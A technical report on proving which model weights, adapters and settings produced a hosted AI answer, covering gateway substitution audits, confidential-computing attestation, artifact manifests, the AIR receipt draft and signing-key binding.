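# Binding AI inference responses to the exact model artifacts that produced them

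## Why attesting a server does not by itself identify the model behind an answer

Binding an inference response to its model artifacts means attaching a signed record, called a receipt, to each answer from a hosted AI model. The receipt uses digests to identify the files and settings behind the answer. A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function, and it changes if even one bit of the input changes. The technique builds on confidential computing, which runs software inside hardware that shields it from the machine's owner and signs statements about what it has loaded.

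Most users of large language models have no copy of the model and reach it through an application programming interface (API). Their application sends a prompt and the name of the model it wants, and the service returns text with a field that names a model. The provider's own software writes that field. The field does not depend on the base weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, so a server running a smaller model, or a copy compressed to lower numerical precision, can return the same name. The obvious motive for substitution is money, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it can also happen without any intent to cheat, for example when an overloaded service sends requests to a less busy variant.

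### What audits of resold models found

Most of the evidence of substitution concerns gateways, services that receive a request and pass it to whoever runs the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", gateways that sell access to proprietary models using the seller's own credentials and do not disclose where requests go. The team started with code published alongside papers from two 2024 conferences, followed the service addresses in that code to other repositories, and found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers.

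They then audited eight models at each of three of the services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and three more matched the right model but lay unusually far from the official version. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To calibrate the tool, the team set up six endpoints, three honest and three substituting. LLMmap flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven. The result covers only three popular services, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend it to the other 14. Guan (2026) relies on this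 audit in *AEX*, a proposal for signing API responses, to argue that the need is urgent.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied ten commercial gateways. They trained classifiers on official responses, then measured the share of 275 responses per model that the classifier assigned to the advertised model. For GPT-5, the share was 97.09% for both the official API and one gateway, but 13.09% for another gateway.

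In the newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, from 20 gateways. They asked each model 25 questions five times, choosing questions that the real model gets right and cheaper ones tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten gateways that undercut official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so price is a weak guide to which gateways will be flagged. At the gateway with the widest gap, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 40.9% of answers right, against 100% through the official API, and the gap was almost as wide when the team retested it 11 to 18 days later. But seven of the 35 gateway-model pairs tested twice gained or lost a flag.

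Wu and colleagues avoid calling any of this proof of substitution. One flagged gateway had given the model what looked like a coding assistant's instructions, which could lower the score even if the gateway was running the right weights.

### Why testing the answers does not settle the matter

Cai and colleagues formalize the user's question of whether a service runs the model it advertises. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the service does. In the honest case, P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that users send. An outside auditor can only sample answers and test whether the two distributions differ.

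Small changes to a model are hard to detect this way. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell full-precision models from 8-bit versions of the same models, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Detection is harder still when a provider mixes versions. When only 20% of requests went to the compressed version, a statistical test of equality rejected about as often as its 5% false-alarm rate would predict. In simulations by Wu and colleagues using current models, a gateway that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna was flagged only 4% of the time. Rerunning the prompt locally does not help much either, because even with sampling randomness switched off, none of 100 test prompts produced identical text at the API services and on the researchers' own machines.

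Audit methods have improved and become cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask an endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare its choices with those of the official service. Their test needs 250 requests, which cost less than five US cents for the four models they priced, and it detects most complete substitutions among 16 models. Miao and colleagues describe two remaining weaknesses. A changed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or sampling setting can cause the test to reject an endpoint even though the model's weights are the same, and a dishonest gateway can recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

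A more basic limit is that a statistical audit evaluates an endpoint over some period, so a user cannot use it to determine what produced one particular answer, such as a disputed medical summary.

Buying directly from a large vendor removes the gateway but does not solve the problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock exposes hardware-attested inference through its API, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference at all. Although the hardware exists, customers of these APIs still receive only the model's name.

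### What a confidential server can prove

The hardware in question is the trusted execution environment (TEE). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies TEEs to API gateways, defines a TEE as a processor-isolated region whose code and data even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read or modify. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is usually called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

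A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the CPU's protected memory. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer a confidential mode, in which the GPU encrypts its traffic with the confidential VM and can attest its own state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as two TEEs. The CPU side decrypts the user's data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts it in private memory and disables the debugging features that could expose it.

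Isolation alone does not tell a remote user what is running. For that the platform takes measurements, hashes of the software and configuration as they load. Cohere, an AI company that sells attested model hosting, documents how Intel TDX stores them in stages:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | the initial state of the confidential VM, as the hardware builds it |
| RTMR0 | the virtual firmware and its configuration |
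| RTMR1 and RTMR2 | the kernel, boot parameters and operating system components |
| RTMR3 | runtime measurements specific to the workload, such as the inference software and its configuration |

On request, the processor signs the measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed document is called a quote, and attestation evidence is the general term for quotes and their GPU equivalents. A quote also has a short free field, the report data, which software inside the TEE fills with bytes of its choosing. The hardware signature covers this field too. The field often holds a nonce, a random value that the party checking the quote picks fresh each time. A signed quote containing that nonce cannot be an old one that somebody recorded and replayed.

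The verifier checks the evidence. It traces the signature to the chip maker's root key and compares each measurement with the value it expects for an approved build.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documentation describes two routes by which evidence can reach the user, one for each make of processor. On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check model, in which a proxy program on the customer's premises sends the server a nonce and receives the raw evidence. The proxy checks the CPU part itself against AMD's certificates and consults NVIDIA's attestation service about the GPU. On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model, in which the server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an outside verifier, and receives a signed token. The server then presents the token to the customer's proxy, which checks Intel's signature.

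In the background-check approach, the customer gets a response to its own nonce and has to trust fewer third parties. The passport approach saves the customer from appraising the evidence, but the nonce comes from Intel's service. The customer therefore relies on the token's short lifetime, a few minutes at Cohere, to know that the result is recent.

### Where standard attestation stops

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in confidential VMs, explains that attestation measures the machine's state at launch, while the server reads the weights from disk after it has booted. Operators do this because weights run to hundreds of gigabytes and they would rather reuse one system image than build and measure a new one for each model. An inference engine such as vLLM, a widely used open-source server, can therefore have the same measured code whether it loads the advertised model or a cheaper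 one, and the quote is genuine in both cases.

Cohere's list of what its attestation evidence covers includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy (the rules on which software packages may run), and the GPU's firmware and driver. It has no separate entry for model weights. Cohere also sends an attestation certificate with every inference response, so that an application can check the policy, CPU, GPU and software before it relies on the answer. Those checks cover the environment that produced the answer, so a user who wants to know which weights produced it needs a further statement identifying them.

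Measuring the weights at startup still would not identify the model behind each answer, because many services run several versions of one base model at once. They do this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the base model's behaviour. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter adds 131,072, under 1% of that. A server can store many adapters and pick one per request. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) names S-LoRA, Punica and dLoRA as systems that batch many adapters together on shared GPUs. Two customers can therefore send the same prompt to the same attested server, with the same base weights, and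 receive answers from what are in effect different models.

A model's settings also affect its answers. In the shadow-API audit, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, fell from 83.82% at the official API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning budget cut or switched off, though they could not confirm it. A digest of the weights alone would not detect such a change, so this report uses "artifacts" to mean all the files and settings that shape the output: base weights, adapter, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, the chat template that arranges messages into a prompt, and the engine configuration.

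### The four links

A user needs four links to connect a signature to a statement about one answer, and standard attestation provides only the first in this list.

1. Genuine hardware to known code. The quote's signature leads to the chip maker, and the measurements match a build that the user or someone the user trusts has examined. Without this link an operator could imitate the whole arrangement in ordinary software.

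2. Known code to artifact digests. The measured software has to hash what it loads, or refuse to load anything that fails to match a digest fixed in advance. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that computes the digest of its proprietary weights and places it in the evidence, for instance in the report data. The verifier can rely on the digest because it can read the code that computed it. Tinfoil instead commits to a digest in the boot configuration, and the kernel then checks every disk read against it.

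3. Artifact digests to this request. A server that holds several adapters or configurations must record which of them it applied, and to what input. The input needs recording because intermediaries may add to it. Wu and colleagues found five gateways reporting between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (units of text) than the official API for identical requests. A hidden system prompt would explain the surplus, and so would altered accounting.

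4. This request to these response bytes. One signature has to cover both, or an operator could pair a valid record with an answer from somewhere else.

A system can provide the lower links without the upper ones. AEX signs the relation between a request and its response, including responses that arrive in pieces, and works with existing APIs. Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran; if the signer is dishonest, the user learns only that this signer signed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that joins the links. Software inside the TEE creates a signing key, which the hardware attests once. At startup, the software hashes the base model and adapter and signs the resulting measurement. For each inference, it then signs a hash over the system prompt, the committed input, the signed measurement and the output, so the signature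 no longer verifies if any of these changes.

### Whom the user trusts, and whom not

The adversary throughout is the operator of the service, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's machines. Either may control the host operating system, the hypervisor, the disks and the network. With that control, the adversary can rename a model, swap a weight file after boot, change a sampling setting, replay old evidence, or run the advertised model on one attested server to pass checks while sending most traffic elsewhere. The operator of a gateway between the user and the service is a second possible adversary, who can read and rewrite both the request and the response.

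The user still has to trust the chip makers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this means trusting that the private key at the root of the hardware has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. Cai and colleagues describe this as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the manufacturer's integrity. A buyer may well prefer to trust the manufacturer, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA gain nothing when a hosting company serves a cheaper model, but the manufacturer's integrity is still an assumption.

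The user also has to trust the measured code, and a matching hash is not evidence that the code behaves correctly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a measurement identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to audited source that others can rebuild to the same hash. This matters more here than in most uses of attestation because the measured code computes the artifact digests and signs the receipts, so a bug could make it record one adapter and run another. The verifier and its list of expected values must also be correct. Cohere both sells its service and writes the code inside the TEE, so users could object that they are relying on the seller's word. Cohere addresses this by publishing the source with reproducible builds and releasing the expected measurements in signed, publicly logged form.

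An operator can still withhold the receipt or decline to answer, so a client that requires receipts has to treat a missing one as a failure.

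## Giving the weights, adapter and settings a reproducible digest

Identifying a model by digest in a receipt requires deciding which bytes the digest covers, and settings outside the weight files are easy to miss.

The launch command that vLLM (2026) published for Thinking Machines' Inkling model shows how many settings there can be. It selects a copy of the weights in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, and sets a tokenizer mode, a parser for the model's reasoning and another for its tool calls. It also splits the model across eight GPUs and turns on speculative decoding, a way of generating text faster. Two environment variables change how the engine runs. Only the choice of NVFP4 affects the weight files. The command identifies those files by repository name alone, so it could load different weights if the publisher updates the repository.

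### What the manifest should list

An artifact manifest is a file that lists every artifact with its own hash. Hashing the manifest then gives one short digest for the whole set. For a hosted language model, the manifest needs at least these entries:

| Artifact | What changes if the operator alters it |
|---|---|
| Base weight files and model configuration | the model itself, including its numerical precision |
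| Adapter weights, rank and scale | the behaviour added to the base model, and how strongly it applies |
| Tokenizer | how text becomes the numbers that the model reads |
| Chat template | how messages become one prompt, including any text the template inserts |
| Engine software, by exact version | the code that runs the model |
| Launch flags and environment variables | context length, quantization while loading, parsers, default sampling settings |
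| Draft model | the tokens proposed during speculative decoding |
| Fixed system prompt | the instructions placed before every request |

An adapter's weight file does not fully determine its effect. The formula W + BA given earlier leaves out a scale factor s. The full formula is W + sBA, where s depends on a configuration file stored beside the adapter's weights. Standard LoRA sets s = α/r, where r is the rank (the inner dimension that B and A share) and α is a constant chosen for training. Rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant, sets s = α/√r. The adapters in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* have r = 64 and α = 64, so s is 1 under the first rule and 8 under the second. Changing one flag could therefore multiply the adapter's contribution to the layer's weights by eight without changing the hash of the adapter's weights.

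Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can happen before or during loading. An operator who converts the weights in advance gets new files with a new digest, and nothing in that digest shows which model they came from. An engine that quantizes while loading reads the original files, so the weight digest stays the same and only a launch flag records the change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.4% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, for a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, against 58.9% for a 16-bit version, although the two runs also differed in context size. To make a converted copy traceable to its original, the paper's design uses code inside a TEE that quantizes the original weights, hashes both versions and signs the pair of digests. Anyone who knows the original's digest can then accept the second digest as that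 of a quantized version.

The draft model also belongs on the list, though the reason is less obvious. In speculative decoding, a predictor that uses little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. The predictor is often a separate model with its own weights, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, tells customers to supply one trained against the same base model and quantization that they serve. Alauda's *Speculative Decoding for vLLM Inference Services* states that the technique leaves the output distribution unchanged, which would make the draft model irrelevant to the answer. But *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for signed receipts, counts speculative decoding among the optimizations that can make the running model differ numerically from the hashed files. They can both be right, because the checking rule preserves the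 distribution in exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, and grouping tokens differently changes the rounding. Recording the draft model takes one line in the manifest, and it also helps if a bug in the engine's checking code lets that model affect the answer.

Even a complete manifest doesn't fully specify the code that runs. By default, vLLM selects the attention backend, which is the GPU code for the model's attention layers. For one model family, vLLM can override an explicit choice of backend and fall back to other code if the hardware doesn't support that choice. The same flags can therefore run different code on different machines, and the results will be close but may not match bit for bit. To identify which code ran, an operator can list the GPU type in the manifest or have the engine log the backend it selected.

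The adapter choice, temperature and messages vary with each request, so they belong in the receipt. The manifest holds the defaults, the available adapters and any fixed system prompt. AIR has no separate field for the system prompt because its request hash covers the whole request as one string, and Tsyrulnikov leaves a separate system-prompt hash to a future version. Operators often want to keep this prompt secret. Publishing only its hash hides a long prompt, but anyone can guess a short one by hashing likely candidates. Hashing the prompt together with a random value prevents this, and the operator can give that value to an auditor who needs to check the prompt.

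### The three hash schemes in AIR

AIR is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. Tsyrulnikov published the current version on 5 July 2026. Every AIR receipt has a 32-byte `model_hash` field, and an optional field records which of three schemes the operator used to compute the hash.

The simplest scheme, `sha256-single`, is the SHA-256 hash of one weight file. Anyone who has the file can reproduce the hash with a standard command-line tool. The scheme suits a small model stored in a single file, but it leaves out the tokenizer, the template and all the settings.

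Large models are split into many files, called shards. `sha256-concat` joins these weight files in order of file name and hashes the result. The hash still covers only the weights, and it doesn't record where one file ends and the next begins, so a file containing `ab` followed by one containing `c` gives the same hash as `a` followed by `bc`. This would be hard to exploit, because shifting a boundary would normally produce files that the engine cannot load. A more practical drawback is that when one shard changes, the server has to rehash that shard and every shard after it.

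With `sha256-manifest`, the operator hashes a manifest of per-file hashes. This is the only one of the three options that can include tokenizer and configuration files, as the list above requires. AIR does not fix the manifest's layout, so two people who list the same files in a different order, or with different line endings, will get different digests. The easiest remedy is for the operator to publish the manifest. A client can then hash the published bytes and check individual entries against its own copies of the files.

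If the operator does not state a scheme, the client can still compare `model_hash` with a value it already trusts, but it cannot recompute the hash. AIR requires clients to reject any scheme outside these three. The receipt's model name and version are free text from the operator, so they add no evidence.

### A manifest with one base model and two adapters

Suppose a company runs one base model with two adapters, one for legal questions and one for medical questions. Its manifest might look like this, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

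```
adapters/legal/config.json             7d30
adapters/legal/weights.safetensors     a812
adapters/medical/config.json           2f97
adapters/medical/weights.safetensors   e45b
base/chat_template.jinja               0c6e
base/config.json                       55e1
base/tokenizer.json                    91d4
base/weights-1-of-2.safetensors        3f9a
base/weights-2-of-2.safetensors        b07c
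engine/image                           c3a8
engine/launch-flags.json               68bf
prompt/system.txt                      1be2
```

The SHA-256 hash of this text is the manifest digest, say `4d71`. If the company retrains the legal adapter, its weight file changes, so the second line becomes, say, `09cd`. The other eleven lines stay the same. The manifest digest then changes to an unrelated value such as `e2f6`.

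A client with both manifests can see that only the legal adapter's weights changed, but a client with only the two digests can't tell what changed. This is a nuisance for the medical users, whose expected digest no longer matches even though every file behind their answers is the same. On a server that adds adapters every day, this mismatch would occur daily.

There are two ways to avoid this. The receipt can include the digest of the adapter used for the response alongside the manifest digest, so that a medical user can ignore changes to the legal adapter. Alternatively, the company can publish separate manifests for the base model alone, the base with the legal adapter, and the base with the medical adapter. A client then checks a single value, but a new base model or engine version changes every manifest.

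*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a single digest for the base model and adapter together. This works for a server with one fixed adapter, but when the digest changes, the client cannot tell whether the adapter or the base model is new.

### Hashing the copy that the engine will use

A correct digest proves little if the operator can change the file afterwards. Suppose the measured code reads the weight files from disk and confirms their hashes, and the inference engine then reopens the files to load them. A malicious host controls the disk, so it can supply the advertised weights for the first read and a cheaper model's weights for the second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap.

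To ensure that the engine uses the same bytes that were hashed, the TEE reads each file once into its protected memory, hashes that copy, and loads the model from it. This works because the host cannot alter protected memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies this rule to users' private inputs, and the rule works for weights for the same reason.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for training data. If a dataset fits in protected memory, one hash at load time is enough. Many programs instead memory-map large files, so the operating system fetches pieces from disk only when the program needs them. The host could alter those pieces at any time, so the TEE has to measure each piece at the time of use. Loading libraries often memory-map weight files too, so the same problem arises there.

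Hashing at startup takes noticeable time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports the average time over five runs for a single SHA-256 hash of the weights, measured on an Intel TDX virtual machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

| Model | Time to hash | Approximate size at 16 bits | Implied throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
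| Ministral-8B | 58.4 s | 16 GB | 0.27 GB/s |
| gemma-2-9b | 65.1 s | 18 GB | 0.28 GB/s |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.1 s | 14 GB | 0.24 GB/s |

The last two columns are estimates that assume two bytes per parameter. At the same rates, a model with 400 billion parameters would occupy 800 GB and take roughly 48 to 56 minutes to hash. These times assume that hashing time grows in proportion to model size, up to a model about fifty times larger than those tested. The assumed precision does not affect them as long as it is the same for the small and large models.

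The real figure is probably lower. The 7-billion-parameter model took as long as the 8-billion one, which suggests some of the time does not depend on size. Tinfoil's packaging tool, running on different hardware, is also much faster. Tinfoil reports that it packaged the 554 GB of Kimi K2 in 13 minutes 25 seconds, or 0.69 GB per second, including the time to write and hash a disk image. At that rate, 800 GB would take about 19 minutes. A manifest also helps because it lets a server hash separate shards in parallel. A single SHA-256 hash over all the weights has to process them in order, so it cannot use several processor cores at once.

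Hashing delays the server each time it starts but doesn't slow responses afterwards. The delay matters little for a service that keeps its model loaded for weeks, but one that starts extra servers when demand rises would have to wait each time. Replacing an adapter takes much less time if the adapter has its own manifest entry. The adapters in the same paper have about 2.1% as many parameters as the base model, so hashing one for Ministral-8B should take a little over a second.

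### Checking very large weights as the server reads them

An 800 GB model would not fit in the 128 GB of memory on that test machine, so the server could not hold a complete copy in memory and hash it before loading. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes the need for a complete copy in memory. It splits the data into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one root hash remains. A server that has the root hash can check any single block using only that block and the hashes on the path from it to the root.

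Tinfoil's servers use dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature, to check each disk read against a root hash set in the measured boot configuration. *Modelwrap* (2026), Tinfoil's tool for preparing the weights, uses 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, so one block of the hash tree holds 128 hashes.

Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example configuration for Gemma 4 31B, whose disk image is 62.6 GB, or 15,277,999 blocks. The hashes of these blocks fill 119,360 tree blocks, and the hashes of those fill another 933. The next two levels have 8 blocks and 1 block, and the hash of that last block is the root. Checking a block of the image therefore means hashing it and at most four tree blocks above it. The tree adds 120,302 blocks, or 0.79% of the image, which matches the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

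When vLLM reads a block that does not match, the kernel returns a read error and vLLM never receives the data. vLLM needs no modification because the kernel does the check.

Checking every read slows loading. In Tinfoil's tests on fast solid-state disks, loading a model that was not already in the memory cache took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks stop and inference runs at full speed. After that, the integrity of the weights depends on the GPU's own protection.

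Reproducing a root hash takes more care than reproducing a file hash. The tree covers a disk image, and a different version of the tool that builds the image could arrange the same files differently and produce another root. Tinfoil therefore runs the build inside a container with fixed tool versions. Its documentation also gives each image layout a schema number, so that anyone with the same model revision and schema number gets the same root. The tool mixes a value derived from the model's name and revision into every hash, so identical weights under two names have different roots. A client therefore cannot use root hashes to tell whether two products run the same model.

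### What Tinfoil publishes about its weights

For each deployment, the operator writes a configuration file that serves much the same purpose as the manifest above. The example in *Model weights* lists the model's repository on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models) and its exact revision, the root hash of the weight image, the SHA-256 digest of the software package containing vLLM, and the full vLLM command line. The image holds the model's configuration files as well as its weights. According to Tinfoil, the file goes into a public code repository, and the measurements of each release go into a public log that accepts only additions. An operator who later swaps the model has to publish a new release, and the old one stays on record.

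A user can check the weights by running the open-source packaging tool on the same revision and comparing the root hash with the one in the attestation evidence. Few users will download 62.6 GB to do this, but one careful researcher can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Tinfoil wrote in 2026 that it had seen no other inference provider offer a guarantee this strong. Tinfoil was describing its own product, but the claim is consistent with the earlier finding that Cohere's list of attested components has no entry for model weights.

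### Digests for weights that outsiders cannot see

Rebuilding a digest requires the weights, which the vendors of most leading commercial models keep secret. Such a vendor can still hash the weights and have the server attest the result. Tinfoil supports this for private models, and the vendor can encrypt the image so that only an attested TEE receives the key. Users see the same root hash as long as the weights stay the same, so a hospital that tested a model in March can check in June that it is still using the weights it tested. However, the digest doesn't show which model the weights belong to, so it would also stay the same if the vendor had served a small model under a large model's name from the first day.

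The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed format for vendors that send secret weights to a customer's machines. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. A key server releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose measurement is on the list. In a trial run with simulated evidence, the key server released the key to the approved software and refused it when the measurement changed. This protects the vendor's weights but gives the user no information about the model's quality or origin.

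*Attestable Audit* proposes a way to attach verified properties to a secret model's digest. The vendor gives the weight file S to an auditing program inside a TEE. The program hashes the file, runs a test such as a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in the model's input), and produces the record

d = (H(S), test configuration, result).

The hardware then signs evidence that contains H(d). The record is public, while the weights remain secret. A user who wants to rely on it makes three checks:

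1. The measurement in the evidence matches the auditing program, which the user or someone else can rebuild from public source.
2. The hash of the published record matches the one in the evidence.
3. The weight digest in the record matches the digest that the live server attests.

If all three hold, the weights now serving requests are the ones that produced that result. The user still does not know who trained the model or how large it is, but for many purposes the test result matters more. The vendor needs to run the audit only once, because the record of a finished test does not have to be fresh. If the chip maker revokes the firmware version that the audit ran on, the record becomes invalid and the vendor has to repeat the audit.

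The prototype in *Attestable Audit* is much more modest than the design: it runs a syntax check and a security scanner on Python code, and has not been tried on model weights. Earlier, similarly named work by Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B language model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments. In their protocol, the server that later answers users compares the hash of the model it loads with the audited model's hash and stops if they differ. Their enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a GPU outside an enclave, so testing a large model this way would need confidential GPUs.

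Tinfoil (2026) describes a collaboration with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, who was working on evaluating frontier models inside enclaves. The AI company supplies its weights and the auditor supplies the test. The weights never leave the enclave, and the auditor takes away only the results both sides agreed to release.

A vendor can also run many audits and publish only the flattering ones. The signed record proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but it doesn't show how many other tests the model failed. *Attestable Audit* therefore recommends that users specify in advance which test configurations they require, so the vendor cannot choose them after seeing the results.

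## Binding the signing key to CPU and GPU evidence

Anyone with a key pair can sign a receipt that lists the right digests. Before relying on a receipt, a client needs to know that the signing key belongs to measured software in a TEE. Key binding establishes this by putting the key's public half in the attestation evidence:

1. The measured software generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key in protected memory.
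2. It puts the public key, or a hash that covers it, in the report data and requests a quote.
3. The processor signs the quote, which contains both the measurements and the report data.
4. The software signs receipts with the private key.

The client checks the quote, then confirms that the key bound in it verifies the receipt. One quote can support any number of receipts, so the hardware does not have to sign every response.

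### What goes wrong with an unbound key

Suppose an operator runs the approved software in a genuine confidential VM, whose quote contains the public key K_good. The operator also runs a cheaper model on an ordinary server and generates another key pair there, with public key K_bad. The operator uses the matching private key to sign receipts for the cheaper model's answers, and each receipt lists the expensive model's digest and cites the genuine VM's quote. Both the receipt's signature and the quote are valid, so the client can detect the fraud only by comparing K_bad with K_good.

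Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) call this a key substitution attack in *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*. They describe it for certificate requests, where an applicant attaches evidence about a well-protected key but signs with a different one. They propose the same comparison as a remedy.

An AIR receipt doesn't contain the public key or an identifier for it, so the client has to get the key from another source. If that source is the operator's website, a valid signature shows only that the operator signed. Tsyrulnikov allows services to use such receipts as a signed log but forbids presenting the log as evidence about a TEE.

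Cohere's web app displays a green shield with attestation details for each model, but the company's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to treat that display as proof, because nothing ties the details to their own connection. The customer-side proxy provides that link. It checks that the server's public encryption key is bound to the attested TEE, and sends the prompt only if the check passes. That key protects incoming prompts; a receipt needs the same kind of binding for a signing key.

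Binding does not help if an intruder steals the bound private key, because the key still matches the genuine quote. The measured code must therefore keep the key inside the TEE, and replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a theft.

The processor also signs report data without checking it. Reddy and colleagues point out that a process inside the TEE could act as a proxy for an outsider by submitting a hash that covers the outsider's key. They would prefer the attestation key to sign an explicit statement that includes the public key and properties such as whether software can export the private half. A TDX quote has a fixed layout with no place for such a statement, so designers use the report data instead. The verifier must then establish from the source code behind the measurements that the software submits only keys it generated itself.

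### How AIR binds a key on Intel TDX

TDX report data is 64 bytes long. An Ed25519 public key, the type AIR uses, takes up 32 of them, which leaves too little room for everything else the draft binds. AIR therefore joins the values into one string, hashes it with SHA-512 and fills the report data with the 64-byte result.

The draft specifies the string exactly, so that different programs will compute the same digest. It has seven fields, in this order:

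| Field | Encoding | Bytes in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain label, `cyntrisec-tdx-envelope-v2` | length prefix, then ASCII text | 4 + 25 |
| Platform identifier, such as `gcp-cs-tdx` | length prefix, then UTF-8 text | 4 + 10 |
| Protocol version | 4-byte integer, no prefix | 4 |
| Public key for the encrypted connection | length prefix, then the key | 4 + 32 |
| Ed25519 receipt signing key | length prefix, then the key | 4 + 32 |
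| Session nonce | length prefix, then the nonce | 4 + 32 |
| Platform-evidence flag | `00` if there is no further evidence; `01` and a 32-byte hash if there is | 1 or 33 |

Each length prefix is a 4-byte unsigned integer that gives the size of the field after it. All integers put the most significant byte first. With these example values, the string is 156 bytes long without the optional hash and 188 bytes with it. In symbols,

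report data = SHA-512(field 1 ‖ field 2 ‖ … ‖ field 7),

where ‖ joins two strings of bytes.

The length prefixes prevent the boundary ambiguity that affects `sha256-concat`. The domain label ensures that if the same software hashes similar fields for a different protocol, the results differ, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

Including the connection key lets a client send its prompt over an encrypted channel that ends in the environment that will sign the receipt. The nonce shows that the quote is recent. If the receipt also contains a nonce, the client has to check that the two are equal.

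The server sends the seven inputs alongside the quote because the client cannot recover the signing key from the digest. The client hashes the inputs and compares the result with the report data. If an operator substitutes its own signing key, the two values don't match and the client rejects the quote.

### How AWS Nitro differs

Binding the key is simpler with Nitro Enclaves. The `user_data` field in their attestation document is large enough to hold the public key itself, so a client does not need to rebuild a hash from separate inputs. The Nitro Security Module, which issues these documents, signs the field along with the measurements. The client validates the document against Amazon's root certificate, reads the key from `user_data` and checks that it matches the key that verifies the receipt.

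Users also have to trust different companies on the two platforms. On TDX, Intel vouches for the hardware, while another company usually runs the machine. On Nitro, Amazon does both, which gives less protection to a user who regards the cloud provider as the adversary.

### Why the key has one purpose and the receipt cites one document

AIR requires that the bound key sign only AIR receipts. If a server also used that key to prove its identity by signing any challenge a caller sends, an attacker could send the bytes that AIR signs for a false receipt and get back a valid signature. This is why the TDX construction has separate fields for the connection key and the signing key. A server that also needs to sign logs or access tokens has to generate and attest another key for them.

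The `attestation_doc_hash` field in a receipt identifies its evidence. On TDX, this field is the SHA-256 hash of the raw quote, excluding the certificates that a verifier fetches to check the quote. That quote must be the one that binds the signing key and contains the measurements the client relies on.

An operator could run two genuine TEEs, one with the approved software and one with a modified version that writes false digests. The modified server's quote binds the receipt key. If the receipt cites the approved server's quote, the measurements pass. If the client then checks the key against the modified server's quote, the key passes too, and every signature is genuine even though the modified software wrote the receipt. A client that makes both checks on the same quote will reject the receipt.

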